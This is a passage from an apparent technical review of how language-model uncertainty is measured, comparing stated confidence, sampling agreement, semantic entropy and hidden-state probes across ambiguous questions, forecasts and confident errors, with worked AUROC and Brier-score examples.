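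Reinforcement learning has produced better results. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the model's stated confidence. If the chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* = *q*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

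ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% every time would give 0.230, so the model's confidence partly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues argue that the training sharpened a confidence signal already present in the model. The training also changes what the label measures. Once correctness has shaped the ratings, a probe trained on them partly learns to predict correctness, and its results may not carry over to a model without this training.

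### Reasoning before rating

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether longer reasoning improves a model's confidence ratings. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and controlled how long it reasoned before answering. When the model began to end its reasoning early, their software added "Wait" to make it continue.

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning, 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, and up to 0.88 with longer reasoning. Semantic entropy, computed from ten short answers without reasoning, also had an AUROC of 0.88. Stated confidence came close to semantic entropy after about 200 tokens of reasoning on factual questions and about 3,500 on maths.

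At that length, a rating takes far more computation than semantic entropy, whose ten answers averaged 218 tokens in total. The table compares the two methods using similar amounts of computation.

| Questions | Rating, no reasoning | Rating, about 220 tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Factual | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Maths | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Reasoning also changes the answers, so these AUROCs aren't all computed on the same set of right and wrong answers. On maths, accuracy rose from 27% to 56%. The factual results are easier to interpret, because accuracy hardly changed (51% and 53%) while the AUROC of the ratings rose by 0.18. The prompt also included an instruction to keep re-evaluating confidence during the reasoning, so reasoning about the question alone might help less.

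Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no confidence signal it can read out directly, and must first explore possible answers in text. They gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o mini and had it estimate which answer DeepSeek would give. The spread of its estimates predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own ratings. The text therefore contains enough information to detect errors about as well as the ratings do, but Podolak and Verma did not test whether the hidden states also contain it. Their conclusion is too strong as a general claim, because Kumaran and colleagues found a confidence signal in hidden states that affected ratings even when the model wrote no reasoning.

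Miao and Ungar report an apparently opposite effect, which they call reasoning contamination. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low-rated questions from the average for high-rated ones, and computed an accuracy direction in the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both a rating and a solution. Taken at face value, the negative cosine means that the hidden states for high-rated questions resembled those for questions the model tended to get wrong.

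However, the combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt. The model had not yet written any reasoning, so reasoning cannot have caused the change. The difference must come from the prompt itself, perhaps because asking for a solution changes how the model prepares its reply. These figures also describe differences between averages, so they are not comparable with the cosine of below 0.04 between the ridge probes.

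The two findings are compatible. Podolak and Verma show that confidence ratings improve when the model reasons first. Miao and Ungar show that asking for a solution along with the rating changes the hidden state before the model writes either. Podolak and Verma's experiment is more relevant to how reasoning affects stated confidence, though it covers only one model and a small set of questions.

In Cacioli's study of seven models, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 gave lower confidence ratings when its reasoning was longer. The correlation was −0.36 after adjusting for question difficulty. Cacioli calls this consistent with reasoning contamination, but Miao and Ungar suggest that effort inflates confidence on hard problems, which would give a positive correlation. Cacioli also mentions a simpler explanation, that harder questions take longer to reason through and get lower ratings.

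If reasoning affects the rating, it also affects where a probe should read. Kumaran and colleagues found that hidden states in Magistral Small predicted stated confidence increasingly well as the reasoning went on, and best at the last reasoning token. A probe that reads only the question has to predict the rating before the model has written the reasoning that helps determine it.

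## Ambiguous questions and chance events

Some disagreements between labels come from faulty measurement, as when a grader marks a right answer wrong or ten samples miss a rare answer. Others would remain even if every measurement were perfect, because the labels are defined differently. This is clearest when a question has several right answers, more than one reading, or an answer that depends on chance.

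### Two sources of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the answer itself. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia has epistemic uncertainty, which they can resolve by looking up the answer. Uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin is aleatoric, and looking things up won't reduce it.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both mathematically. Let *p*\* be the true distribution of answers to a question, and *p* the distribution of the model's answers after grouping by meaning. Then

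−Σ *p*\* ln *p* = −Σ *p*\* ln *p*\* + Σ *p*\* ln(*p*\*/*p*)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is the entropy of the true distribution. The second term is the epistemic part, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one.

An even split between two answers can reflect full knowledge or ignorance, depending on the question. For a fair coin, the aleatoric part is 0.69 nats. A model that answers "heads" half the time has no epistemic uncertainty, and one that answers "heads" nine times in ten has 0.51 nats of it. For the capital of Australia, the aleatoric part is zero, and a model that splits evenly between Canberra and Sydney has 0.69 nats of epistemic uncertainty.

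Tomov and colleagues prove the general version. Whatever distribution a model's answers have, the true distribution could be identical to it, or it could put all its probability on the answer the model gives the least probability. The epistemic part is zero in the first case and at least ln *K* in the second, where *K* is the number of possible answers. Any score computed only from the model's distribution, including sampling agreement and semantic entropy, is the same in both cases.

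Researchers disagree about whether other evidence can separate the two sources of uncertainty. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) clarifies a question in several ways and attributes differences between the answers to the clarified versions to ambiguity in the original question. Tomov and colleagues accept that clarification helps with underspecified questions, but "Name a drug for type 2 diabetes" has several right answers no matter how precisely it is worded. *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (2025) proposes a separate estimator for each source of uncertainty and tests them all by how well they identify questions the model often gets wrong. This is a poor test of an aleatoric estimator, because a model can answer a question correctly every time even when the question has many right answers.

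Whether uncertainty is irreducible or due to missing knowledge also depends on what information counts as available. In the artificial worlds of Dai and colleagues, a fixed rule determines every outcome from the full state of the world, and uncertainty arises only because the reader sees a memo that leaves out part of that state. In one world, the reader must decide whether an AI has leaked a one-letter secret. The lowest achievable error rate rises from 1.9% to 14.5% as the memo reveals less about the letter. The added uncertainty is irreducible for someone who has only the less informative memo, but it is missing knowledge compared with someone who has a fuller one.

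### Three questions under every label

The table shows invented results for a well-informed model that spreads ten samples evenly over the possible answers. The middle question comes from AmbigQA, a set of questions with several readings. The question doesn't specify a country, and the FM band starts at 87.5 MHz in Europe but 76 MHz in Japan.

| | "Name one of the Great Lakes" | "What is the lowest # on the FM dial?" | "How will this fair coin land?" |
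|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Each of the five lakes twice | 87.5 and 76, five times each | Heads and tails, five times each |
| Main answer | Right | Depends on the answer key | Right or wrong by luck |
| Success rate | 1.0 | 0.5, or 1.0 if the key has both readings | 0.5 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ideal stated confidence in one answer | 100% | Share of people asking who mean that reading | 50% |

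The Great Lakes question has the highest semantic entropy in the table, even though the model cannot get it wrong. A model that outputs "Superior" ten times has zero entropy on it and is just as reliable.

For the coin, the ideal entropy is 0.69 if the samples are meant to represent the model's forecast, since a lower value means the samples favour one side. But a model could also answer "It's fifty-fifty" ten times, which would give a semantic entropy of zero even though the answer is correct.

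A single correctness mark is weak evidence of how confident a model is about a coin toss. A model that gives heads a 50% chance is marked wrong if it answers "heads" and the coin lands tails, while a model that is 99% sure of heads is marked right half the time. But over many tosses the marks average 0.5, so a probe trained on them would learn the right probability.

The FM question is different because the best response may be to ask which country the person means. Models often don't split their answers between the possible readings. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B tends to choose one reading of an ambiguous question and answer consistently, which gives it low uncertainty scores. When questions had several right answers, correct responses instead got higher uncertainty scores, which overlapped more with those of wrong responses. For some models, stated confidence was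 a better indicator of ambiguity than token probabilities or agreement between answers.

### More right answers, less agreement

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measured the effect on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. They built the questions mostly from Wikidata and had ten people check the facts. In one template, the model must name a person who received a given award between two years, so widening the range adds right answers without changing the type of question. They tested fifteen confidence measures on several models. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

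| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rose with the number of right answers a question had, while agreement fell. Agreement was close to accuracy on questions with one right answer but 26 points below it on those with six. Stated confidence was far too high throughout, though the gap between it and accuracy shrank from 47 points to 31, mostly because accuracy rose.

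Agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger model knowing more of the right answers and alternating between them. If so, a probe trained on agreement would learn to treat some kinds of knowledge as uncertainty.

The best methods declined only moderately when questions with different numbers of right answers were mixed, although the paper describes the methods as collapsing. The AUROC for predicting correctness fell from 0.80 on single-answer questions to 0.75 on the full mixture for agreement, and from 0.79 to 0.73 for semantic entropy. Adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, instead of measuring how far they agree, gave 0.77 on the mixture. This avoids penalising a model that divides its probability between two right answers.

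### Comparing models with a reference distribution

Tomov and colleagues replaced the correctness mark with a full distribution of right answers. They started from AmbigQA and MAQA, a set of questions with several right answers, and estimated *p*\* for each question as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 mini reworded the question to ask for exactly one answer and extracted a keyword.
2. A program searched about 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both the keyword and a candidate answer.
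3. Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage stated the fact in question.
4. Each answer's share of the remaining passages became its probability.

For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the reference probabilities are about 35%, 36% and 28%. They dropped questions where any candidate answer had no passages, leaving 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

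They then estimated the answer distributions of six models from 30 samples per question and computed the KL divergence from the reference. The table gives the chance that each method ranks two questions in the same order as this divergence does. As with AUROC, guessing scores 0.5. TriviaQA, which has one right answer per question, is included for comparison. The probes were trained to predict the divergence itself from activations at the end of the question.

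| Method (range over six models) | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The high scores for semantic entropy on TriviaQA follow partly from the definitions. When a question has one right answer, the epistemic part is −ln *p*(right answer). If a model spreads its answers evenly over ten meanings, the right one has a probability of at most 0.1, so the epistemic part must be at least 2.30. Low entropy does not guarantee a small epistemic part, because the model may be consistently wrong, but an accurate model seldom is.

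When a question has several right answers, the link between low entropy and closeness to the true distribution disappears, and in the experiments it reversed at high levels of aleatoric uncertainty. For a fair coin flip, for example, the true distribution is even, so a model with low entropy is further from it than one with high entropy. Interpreting a semantic entropy of 0.69 therefore requires knowing how varied the right answers are.

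Tomov and colleagues also conclude that hidden states hold no information beyond the distribution of answers. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover probes, and their results don't quite support the conclusion, since the linear probe beat semantic entropy on MAQA for all six models, by 0.04 to 0.07.

Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the study by Wang and colleagues, where it still reached 0.73 on mixed questions. The two studies used different models, questions and labels. Wang and colleagues labelled answers as right or wrong, while Tomov and colleagues measured how far a model's answers were from the proportions in Wikipedia. A score that helps predict whether an answer is right can be nearly useless for predicting that distance.

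### What a reference distribution assumes

Unlike a single answer key, a reference distribution gives credit for every listed answer and lets researchers tell whether an even split reflects knowledge or ignorance. But it also contains a judgement about how often a well-informed model should give each answer.

The physical setup justifies that judgement for a coin, and the rules justify it in the artificial worlds of Dai and colleagues. Corpus counts have a weaker justification, which is that a model trained on enough text should reproduce the frequencies in it. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that no one has shown that language models approach these frequencies. They repeated the counts on two other large collections of text and got similar distributions, which is good evidence that the counts are stable but doesn't show that models ought to match them.

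Suppose the reference distribution gives each of the five Great Lakes 20%, and a model always answers "Superior". Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any right answer missing from a model's samples, so the KL divergence is about 2.1 nats. On a question with one right answer, a model that answered correctly about one time in eight would get the same score. Yet "Superior" is always a correct answer here, and it would satisfy someone who wanted the name of a lake.

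This matters especially for chat models. Tomov and colleagues found that the entropy of instruction-tuned models fell to zero on most questions, even those with several right answers, and they count this as a failure to represent the answers. Zero entropy is a failure if the samples are supposed to be a forecast, but not if the user asked for one example. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) assumes less because it compares responses with a set of plausible answers, which specifies the acceptable answers but not how often a model should give each one.

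The KL divergence is also a measure of error, despite the name "epistemic uncertainty". A model that always repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains gets a very high value, although nothing in its answers suggests doubt. Like correctness, the divergence depends on the world as well as on the model.

### Forecasts have only one outcome

Real events have no reference distribution. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on questions about events such as court hearings and football fixtures. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles, reasons, gives an answer and states its probability of being right. The probes read hidden states from layer 21 late in the reasoning, and the label is whether the answer turned out right.

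On ten forecasts for each of 302 test questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.756 and 0.758.

One question was which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper facing a terrorism charge, and the answer was Westminster Magistrates' Court. A single outcome like this cannot show whether a stated confidence of, say, 60% was correct.

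Many outcomes together can show that a set of probabilities is wrong. When the model stated a confidence of about 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. If 100 independent forecasts each had a 75% chance of being right, between 66 and 84 of them would nearly always be right, so a shortfall of this size would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Even so, good calibration validates the probabilities only as a group. A forecaster who always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, even if that rate is wrong for every single event. Outcomes can still show which of two forecasters is closer to the true probabilities. The expected log loss, the average of −ln of the probability given to what happened, is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts defined earlier. The aleatoric part is unknown, but it is the same for both forecasters, so subtracting one loss from the other leaves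 only the difference between their epistemic parts.

The number of events limits the precision of such a test. The ten forecasts for one question share an outcome, so 3,020 forecasts contain less information than 3,020 separate events would. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.02 on 3,020 independent forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, and roughly 0.06 on 302. Much of the probe's 0.044 could therefore be noise. Dai and colleagues saw the same effect with a related measure of calibration, which gave a positive error even for the true probabilities at every sample size they tried.

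Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's overconfidence is mainly a failure of self-report, since its hidden states contain a well-calibrated signal. But the equal AUROCs suggest that stated confidence was simply on the wrong scale, since it ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did. The probe learned the scale from resolved outcomes, which could also be used to adjust stated confidence. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of adjustment to other scores in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, fitting the answer's probability to correctness labels cut ECE from 0.64 to 0.06 and left AUROC at 0.74.

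Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with adjusted stated confidence on maths problems, using a model trained to report calibrated confidence. The adjusted confidence had a slightly better ECE, 0.125 against the probe's 0.143. But the probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the next best score, so it carried information on those problems that the alternatives lacked.

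## How often the labels disagree and what that does to a probe's score

When two labels disagree on many questions, a probe that predicts one of them perfectly may get a mediocre score against the other. How much the score drops depends on how many wrong answers the model repeats every time and how many right answers it gives only some of the time.

### A perfect probe that scores 0.70

In a made-up example, a model answers 1,000 questions, and a researcher samples several more answers to each question to see whether they vary.

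| | Samples vary | Samples agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main answer wrong | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Main answer right | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

If we treat variation as a sign of error, the two labels disagree on 280 questions: 160 with wrong answers that stay the same and 120 with right answers that vary.

Now take a probe that outputs exactly "varies" or "steady". Its AUROC against the variation label is 1.0. Scoring it against correctness means comparing each of the 400 wrong answers with each of the 600 right ones, which makes 240,000 pairs:

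- In 240 × 480 = 115,200 pairs, the wrong answer varies and the right one is steady, so the probe has them in the right order.
- In 240 × 120 + 160 × 480 = 105,600 pairs, both vary or both are steady. These are ties and count half.
- In 160 × 120 = 19,200 pairs, the wrong answer is steady and the right one varies, so the order is wrong.

The AUROC is (115,200 + 52,800)/240,000 = 0.70. For any score with only two values, AUROC can be calculated more simply as (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, where *a* is the share of positive cases with the higher value and *b* is the share of negative cases with it. Here *a* is 240/400 = 0.6 and *b* is 120/600 = 0.2, which also gives 0.70.

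A probe that perfectly predicts correctness, outputting 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, also scores imperfectly against the variation label. It outputs 1 for 240 of the 360 varying questions and 160 of the 640 steady ones, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.667 − 0.25)/2 ≈ 0.71. If probes were compared on correctness, the perfect variation probe would rank below an imperfect correctness probe with an AUROC of 0.75.

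Real probes output graded scores, which can break the ties. Suppose a probe ranks every varying question above every steady one, but within each group puts the wrong answers first. Its AUROC against variation is still 1.0, and its AUROC against correctness rises to 220,800/240,000 = 0.92. If it puts the right answers first instead, its AUROC against correctness falls to 0.48. In this example, a probe with a perfect score on variation can therefore score anywhere from 0.48 to 0.92 on correctness, depending on how it ranks right and wrong answers within each group, which AUROC against variation doesn't measure.

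### Three measures on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared three measures of uncertainty on the same questions: stated confidence, agreement among ten samples, and a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They tested five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six groups of questions: popular and obscure subjects from PopQA, short factual questions from SimpleQA, school maths from GSM8K, and easier and harder competition maths from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question group had 500 questions. They trained the probe to predict whether a question's semantic entropy was above the median for that model and group.

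The team registered five hypotheses before running the study, and most of them failed.

| Hypothesis | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Different ways of asking for confidence rank questions similarly | Falsified |
| Sampling agreement is best calibrated, then the probe, then stated confidence | Falsified |
| Features of the question explain where stated confidence departs from the other measures, across models and tasks | Not supported |
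| Comparison of the base and instruction-tuned 7B models | Not testable, because the base model used essentially two of five confidence labels |
| Probes become informative at earlier layers for recall than for reasoning, and in larger models | Partly supported |

The test of the first hypothesis measured confidence with three prompts. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second asked for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The third offered a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The rank correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer, and 0.247 between labels and the choice to answer. The registered target was 0.60.

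Part of the shortfall arises because the models' stated confidence hardly varies. It was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else. A choice with two outcomes also can't match a finer scale perfectly. But these limits don't explain all of the conflict. Under the points scheme, answering is better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they stated a confidence of 90 or higher.

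### Why a correlation of 0.086 became 0.83

Stated confidence and the probe's output had a rank correlation of only 0.086 across all the test questions. After Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each measure, the correlation was 0.83. The calibration itself produced most of the increase, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the two measure the same thing on different scales.

They calibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and question group. Calibration replaces a score with the success rate that usually goes with it, so a score that carries no information becomes the success rate of the whole group. If a model is right on 80% of the questions in an easy group and 20% in a hard group, two uninformative scores would both become about 0.8 for every easy question and about 0.2 for every hard one. Even if each calibrated score also had independent random scatter within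 the groups, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two would correlate at 0.90 over the pooled questions, despite having zero correlation within either group.

The 0.83 therefore mostly reflects differences in difficulty between groups, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. It provides little evidence about whether the two measures pick out the same questions within a group, which is what matters to someone deciding which maths answers to check.

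Cut-offs can also create apparent patterns, such as a strong tendency to understate confidence. When the team counted calibrated values above 0.5 as high, 86 questions had low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, and only 9 had the reverse. But in nine of the ten combinations in this comparison, calibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.5, so it could hardly ever count as high. Without the cut-off, the average difference between the two measures was −0.006.

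### Splitting the Brier score

A measure can also win on calibration because it says little about individual questions. The Brier score, or average squared error, makes this visible because it splits into three parts. Sort the predictions into bins. Let *f* be the average prediction in a bin, *o* the share of its answers that were right, and *ō* the share right overall. Then, averaging over bins weighted by size,

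Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)² − average of (*o* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first part, reliability, measures the same kind of error as ECE, so lower is better despite the name. The second, resolution, is large when the bins have very different success rates, so higher is better. The third depends only on how often the model is right. The equation is exact when all predictions within each bin are equal.

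In the earlier ECE example, the probe gave 90% to ten answers, seven of which were right, and 60% to ten others, six of which were right. Its reliability is 0.02, its resolution is 0.0025 and the third part is 0.2275, so its Brier score is 0.245. Predicting 65% for all twenty answers would make reliability and resolution both zero and give a better Brier score of 0.2275. The probe does worse because its miscalibration adds more to the score than its weak ability to distinguish between answers subtracts.

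The table gives the results for the 842 test questions on which Ghosh and colleagues had all three measures. ECE uses 15 bins, and reliability and resolution use 10.

| Measure | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

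Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Sampling agreement has the worst ECE, but its advantage in resolution is about five times as large as its disadvantage in reliability, which gives it the best Brier score. A paper that reported only ECE would therefore rank the three measures in the opposite order to one that reported only the Brier score.

Even the resolution of 0.032 may overstate how informative stated confidence is. Each group was calibrated separately, so even a useless score would get some resolution from the differences between groups' success rates. The resolution of the other two measures would be raised by the same amount, so within groups the real advantage of sampling agreement may be more than twofold.

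These figures come from one family of fairly small models, and the 842 questions cover only 10 of the 30 combinations. The ECE result also depends on comparing the measures on the same questions. When the team scored each measure on every test question that had it, the three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, and the differences were within sampling error.

### Thirty models and ten tasks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found similarly weak agreement in a larger study, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight multiple-choice tasks, comparing each model's stated confidence, on a scale of 0 to 10, with the probability it gave to its chosen option.

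Zhang and colleagues first averaged both measures over all questions for each combination of task, model and prompt. These averages correlated at 0.483, but question by question the mean correlation was only 0.135. Much as with the 0.83 above, averages can rise and fall together across models and tasks while the individual values are nearly unrelated. When they split the averages by type of model, the correlation fell to 0.26 for base models and −0.005 for instruction-tuned ones. Instruction-tuned models score higher on both measures, which accounted for much of the overall correlation.

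Agreement between the two measures is also weak evidence of good calibration. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher question-level correlation than their base versions (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191.

On two tasks with free-form answers, the team compared stated confidence with semantic entropy from five samples. They reversed the sign of the entropy so that a positive correlation means agreement. On TriviaQA, the correlation for ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 and averaged 0.40, while the matching base models averaged 0.19. On CoQA, where the questions are about passages, the average was 0.08 for the instruction-tuned models and −0.03 for the base models.

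The prompts probably lowered these numbers. Their worked examples included confidence scores that the researchers chose at random, so a model that picked up the pattern would learn that confidence has nothing to do with the answer. Base models rely more on examples to infer what to do, which could explain part of their lower correlations.

Stated confidence also changed for reasons unrelated to the question. Praise at the start of the prompt raised the average rating from 8.43 to 8.81 and cut the correlation between ratings and option probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Harsh criticism and irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised the ratings.

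Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel that maps many different internal states to the same few numbers, which fits the clustering of ratings near the top of the scale. In their data, ratings that were more spread out tended to correlate better with option probabilities, although the gaps between the two were also larger. But the description assumes that the lost signal is option probability. Kumaran and colleagues found that hidden states predict stated confidence much better than token probabilities do, so a low correlation could also mean that stated confidence and option probability reflect partly different things.

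### Wrong answers that never vary

In the invented example, the 160 steady wrong answers account for most of the reduction in the variation probe's score against correctness. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the greedy answer. Across nine Llama and Qwen models, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as models got larger, while the number of other errors fell sharply.

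If that trend continues, agreement among samples will become a worse guide to errors as models improve. Suppose the model in the example improves so that only 80 of its wrong answers vary, while the number of steady wrong answers stays at 160 and a fifth of its right answers still vary. The AUROC against correctness of a probe that predicts variation perfectly then drops from 0.70 to (1 + 0.333 − 0.2)/2 = 0.57.

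Tan and colleagues tested detectors on correct answers mixed with one kind of error at a time. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's own true-or-false check | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
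| Correctness probe, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy is close to what the selection guarantees, because an error with zero entropy can at best tie with a right answer and so adds at most half a point per pair. The result for correctness probes is more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that they will beat chance. They separate steady wrong answers from right ones fairly well, as a probe would need to do to break the ties in the invented example. However, these probes had an advantage because the team trained a separate one for each kind of error.

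Much of this signal is also available from other models' hidden states, as it is for errors in general. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on the model's own hidden states scored 0.825. Probes on the hidden states of two Llama models given the same questions and answers scored 0.813 (3 billion parameters) and 0.874 (70 billion). So a probe's success on steady errors is only weak evidence that it detects the original model's uncertainty.

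### Errors on questions the model can answer

Some steady errors may simply be false beliefs, like the myth that people use 10% of their brains. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that this can't explain. They named them CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". An answer qualifies if it passes three tests:

1. The model can answer the question. With three worked examples in the prompt, one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5 must all match the reference.
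2. The model answers wrongly when the prompt changes. One version has a child asking for help with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
3. The model's certainty in the wrong answer exceeds a threshold.

They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and set the threshold to minimise the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold.

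*HACK*, by much of the same team, uses the same three tests with more prompts. The models answered about two-thirds of TriviaQA questions and one-third of those in Natural Questions correctly six times out of six. When the prompt changed, they got 3.7% to 13.9% of those questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The models' certainty was above the threshold in 9% to 43% of their errors on questions they could answer.

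With ordinary prompts, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer correctly, and 18% of those errors had a high first-token probability. That comes to about 1% of those questions. On Natural Questions, the figure is nearly 4%. These errors are uncommon, but three labels conflict on each one, because the model can answer the question, its answer is wrong, and its measured certainty is high.

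For Mistral-7B with the child prompt, the threshold for a "high" first-token probability was only about 0.5, and most people wouldn't call an answer with a probability of 0.55 certain. The instruction-tuned version gives a stronger example, since about 20% of its errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more.

### Whether confident errors are noise or products of the prompt

These errors could be noise, since any imperfect measure of certainty will leave some wrong answers above a threshold. The 10% to 40% could just be the measure's miss rate.

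Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced confident errors under both the child prompt and the Alice and Bob prompt. They measured overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, using first-token probability, the overlap was 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. If each prompt produced 100 confident errors, the two sets would share about 44, compared with about 10 by chance. The overlap was above chance for every model, dataset and measure in the study, and *HACK* found the same with more neutral prompts.

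This rules out pure noise, but it doesn't show that confident errors are a separate kind of error with its own cause. A model might instead give high probabilities to any answer about a familiar subject, right or wrong, whatever the prompt. And in the Mistral example, more than half of the confident errors under one prompt did not recur under the other.

The errors also occur without strangely worded prompts. *HACK* includes a set of ordinary requests, such as asking for a clear and factually accurate answer, which human raters judged neutral. Error rates with these were 3.7% to 10.6%, not much lower than the 4.2% to 13.9% with the Alice and Bob prompt.

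Still, the prompt always changes, because the test of whether a model can answer uses three worked examples and the prompts that produce the errors use one. So the model makes every such error on a question it answered correctly under the other prompt. It is unclear, then, whether the model's uncertainty about the question is low, as it appears under each prompt separately, or high, as the change of answer suggests.

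*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measured how often answers change in this way by giving 16 models multiple-choice questions and varying the prompt, for example by reordering the answer options. Llama2-13B-Chat got about a third of the questions right on both TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a medical dataset. At least one version of the prompt changed its answer on 22% of the TruthfulQA questions and 61% of the Med-HALT questions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because on TruthfulQA the researchers reordered the worked examples instead of the options. But they fit the idea that errors on common misconceptions mostly persist when the prompt changes, while many medical answers are close to guesses.

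Agreement across prompts is another possible label, and it can reveal uncertainty that repeated sampling from one prompt misses. Ganesh and colleagues averaged four existing detection scores over each group of answers and compared the averages across 16 models. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent questions in 11 of 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in 6 of 12. They conclude that existing detectors pick up consistency, not correctness, which is too strong given that half the tests for correctness found a difference. Significance tests on averages also don't show how well a score sorts individual answers.

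### Sorting errors by which measure misses them

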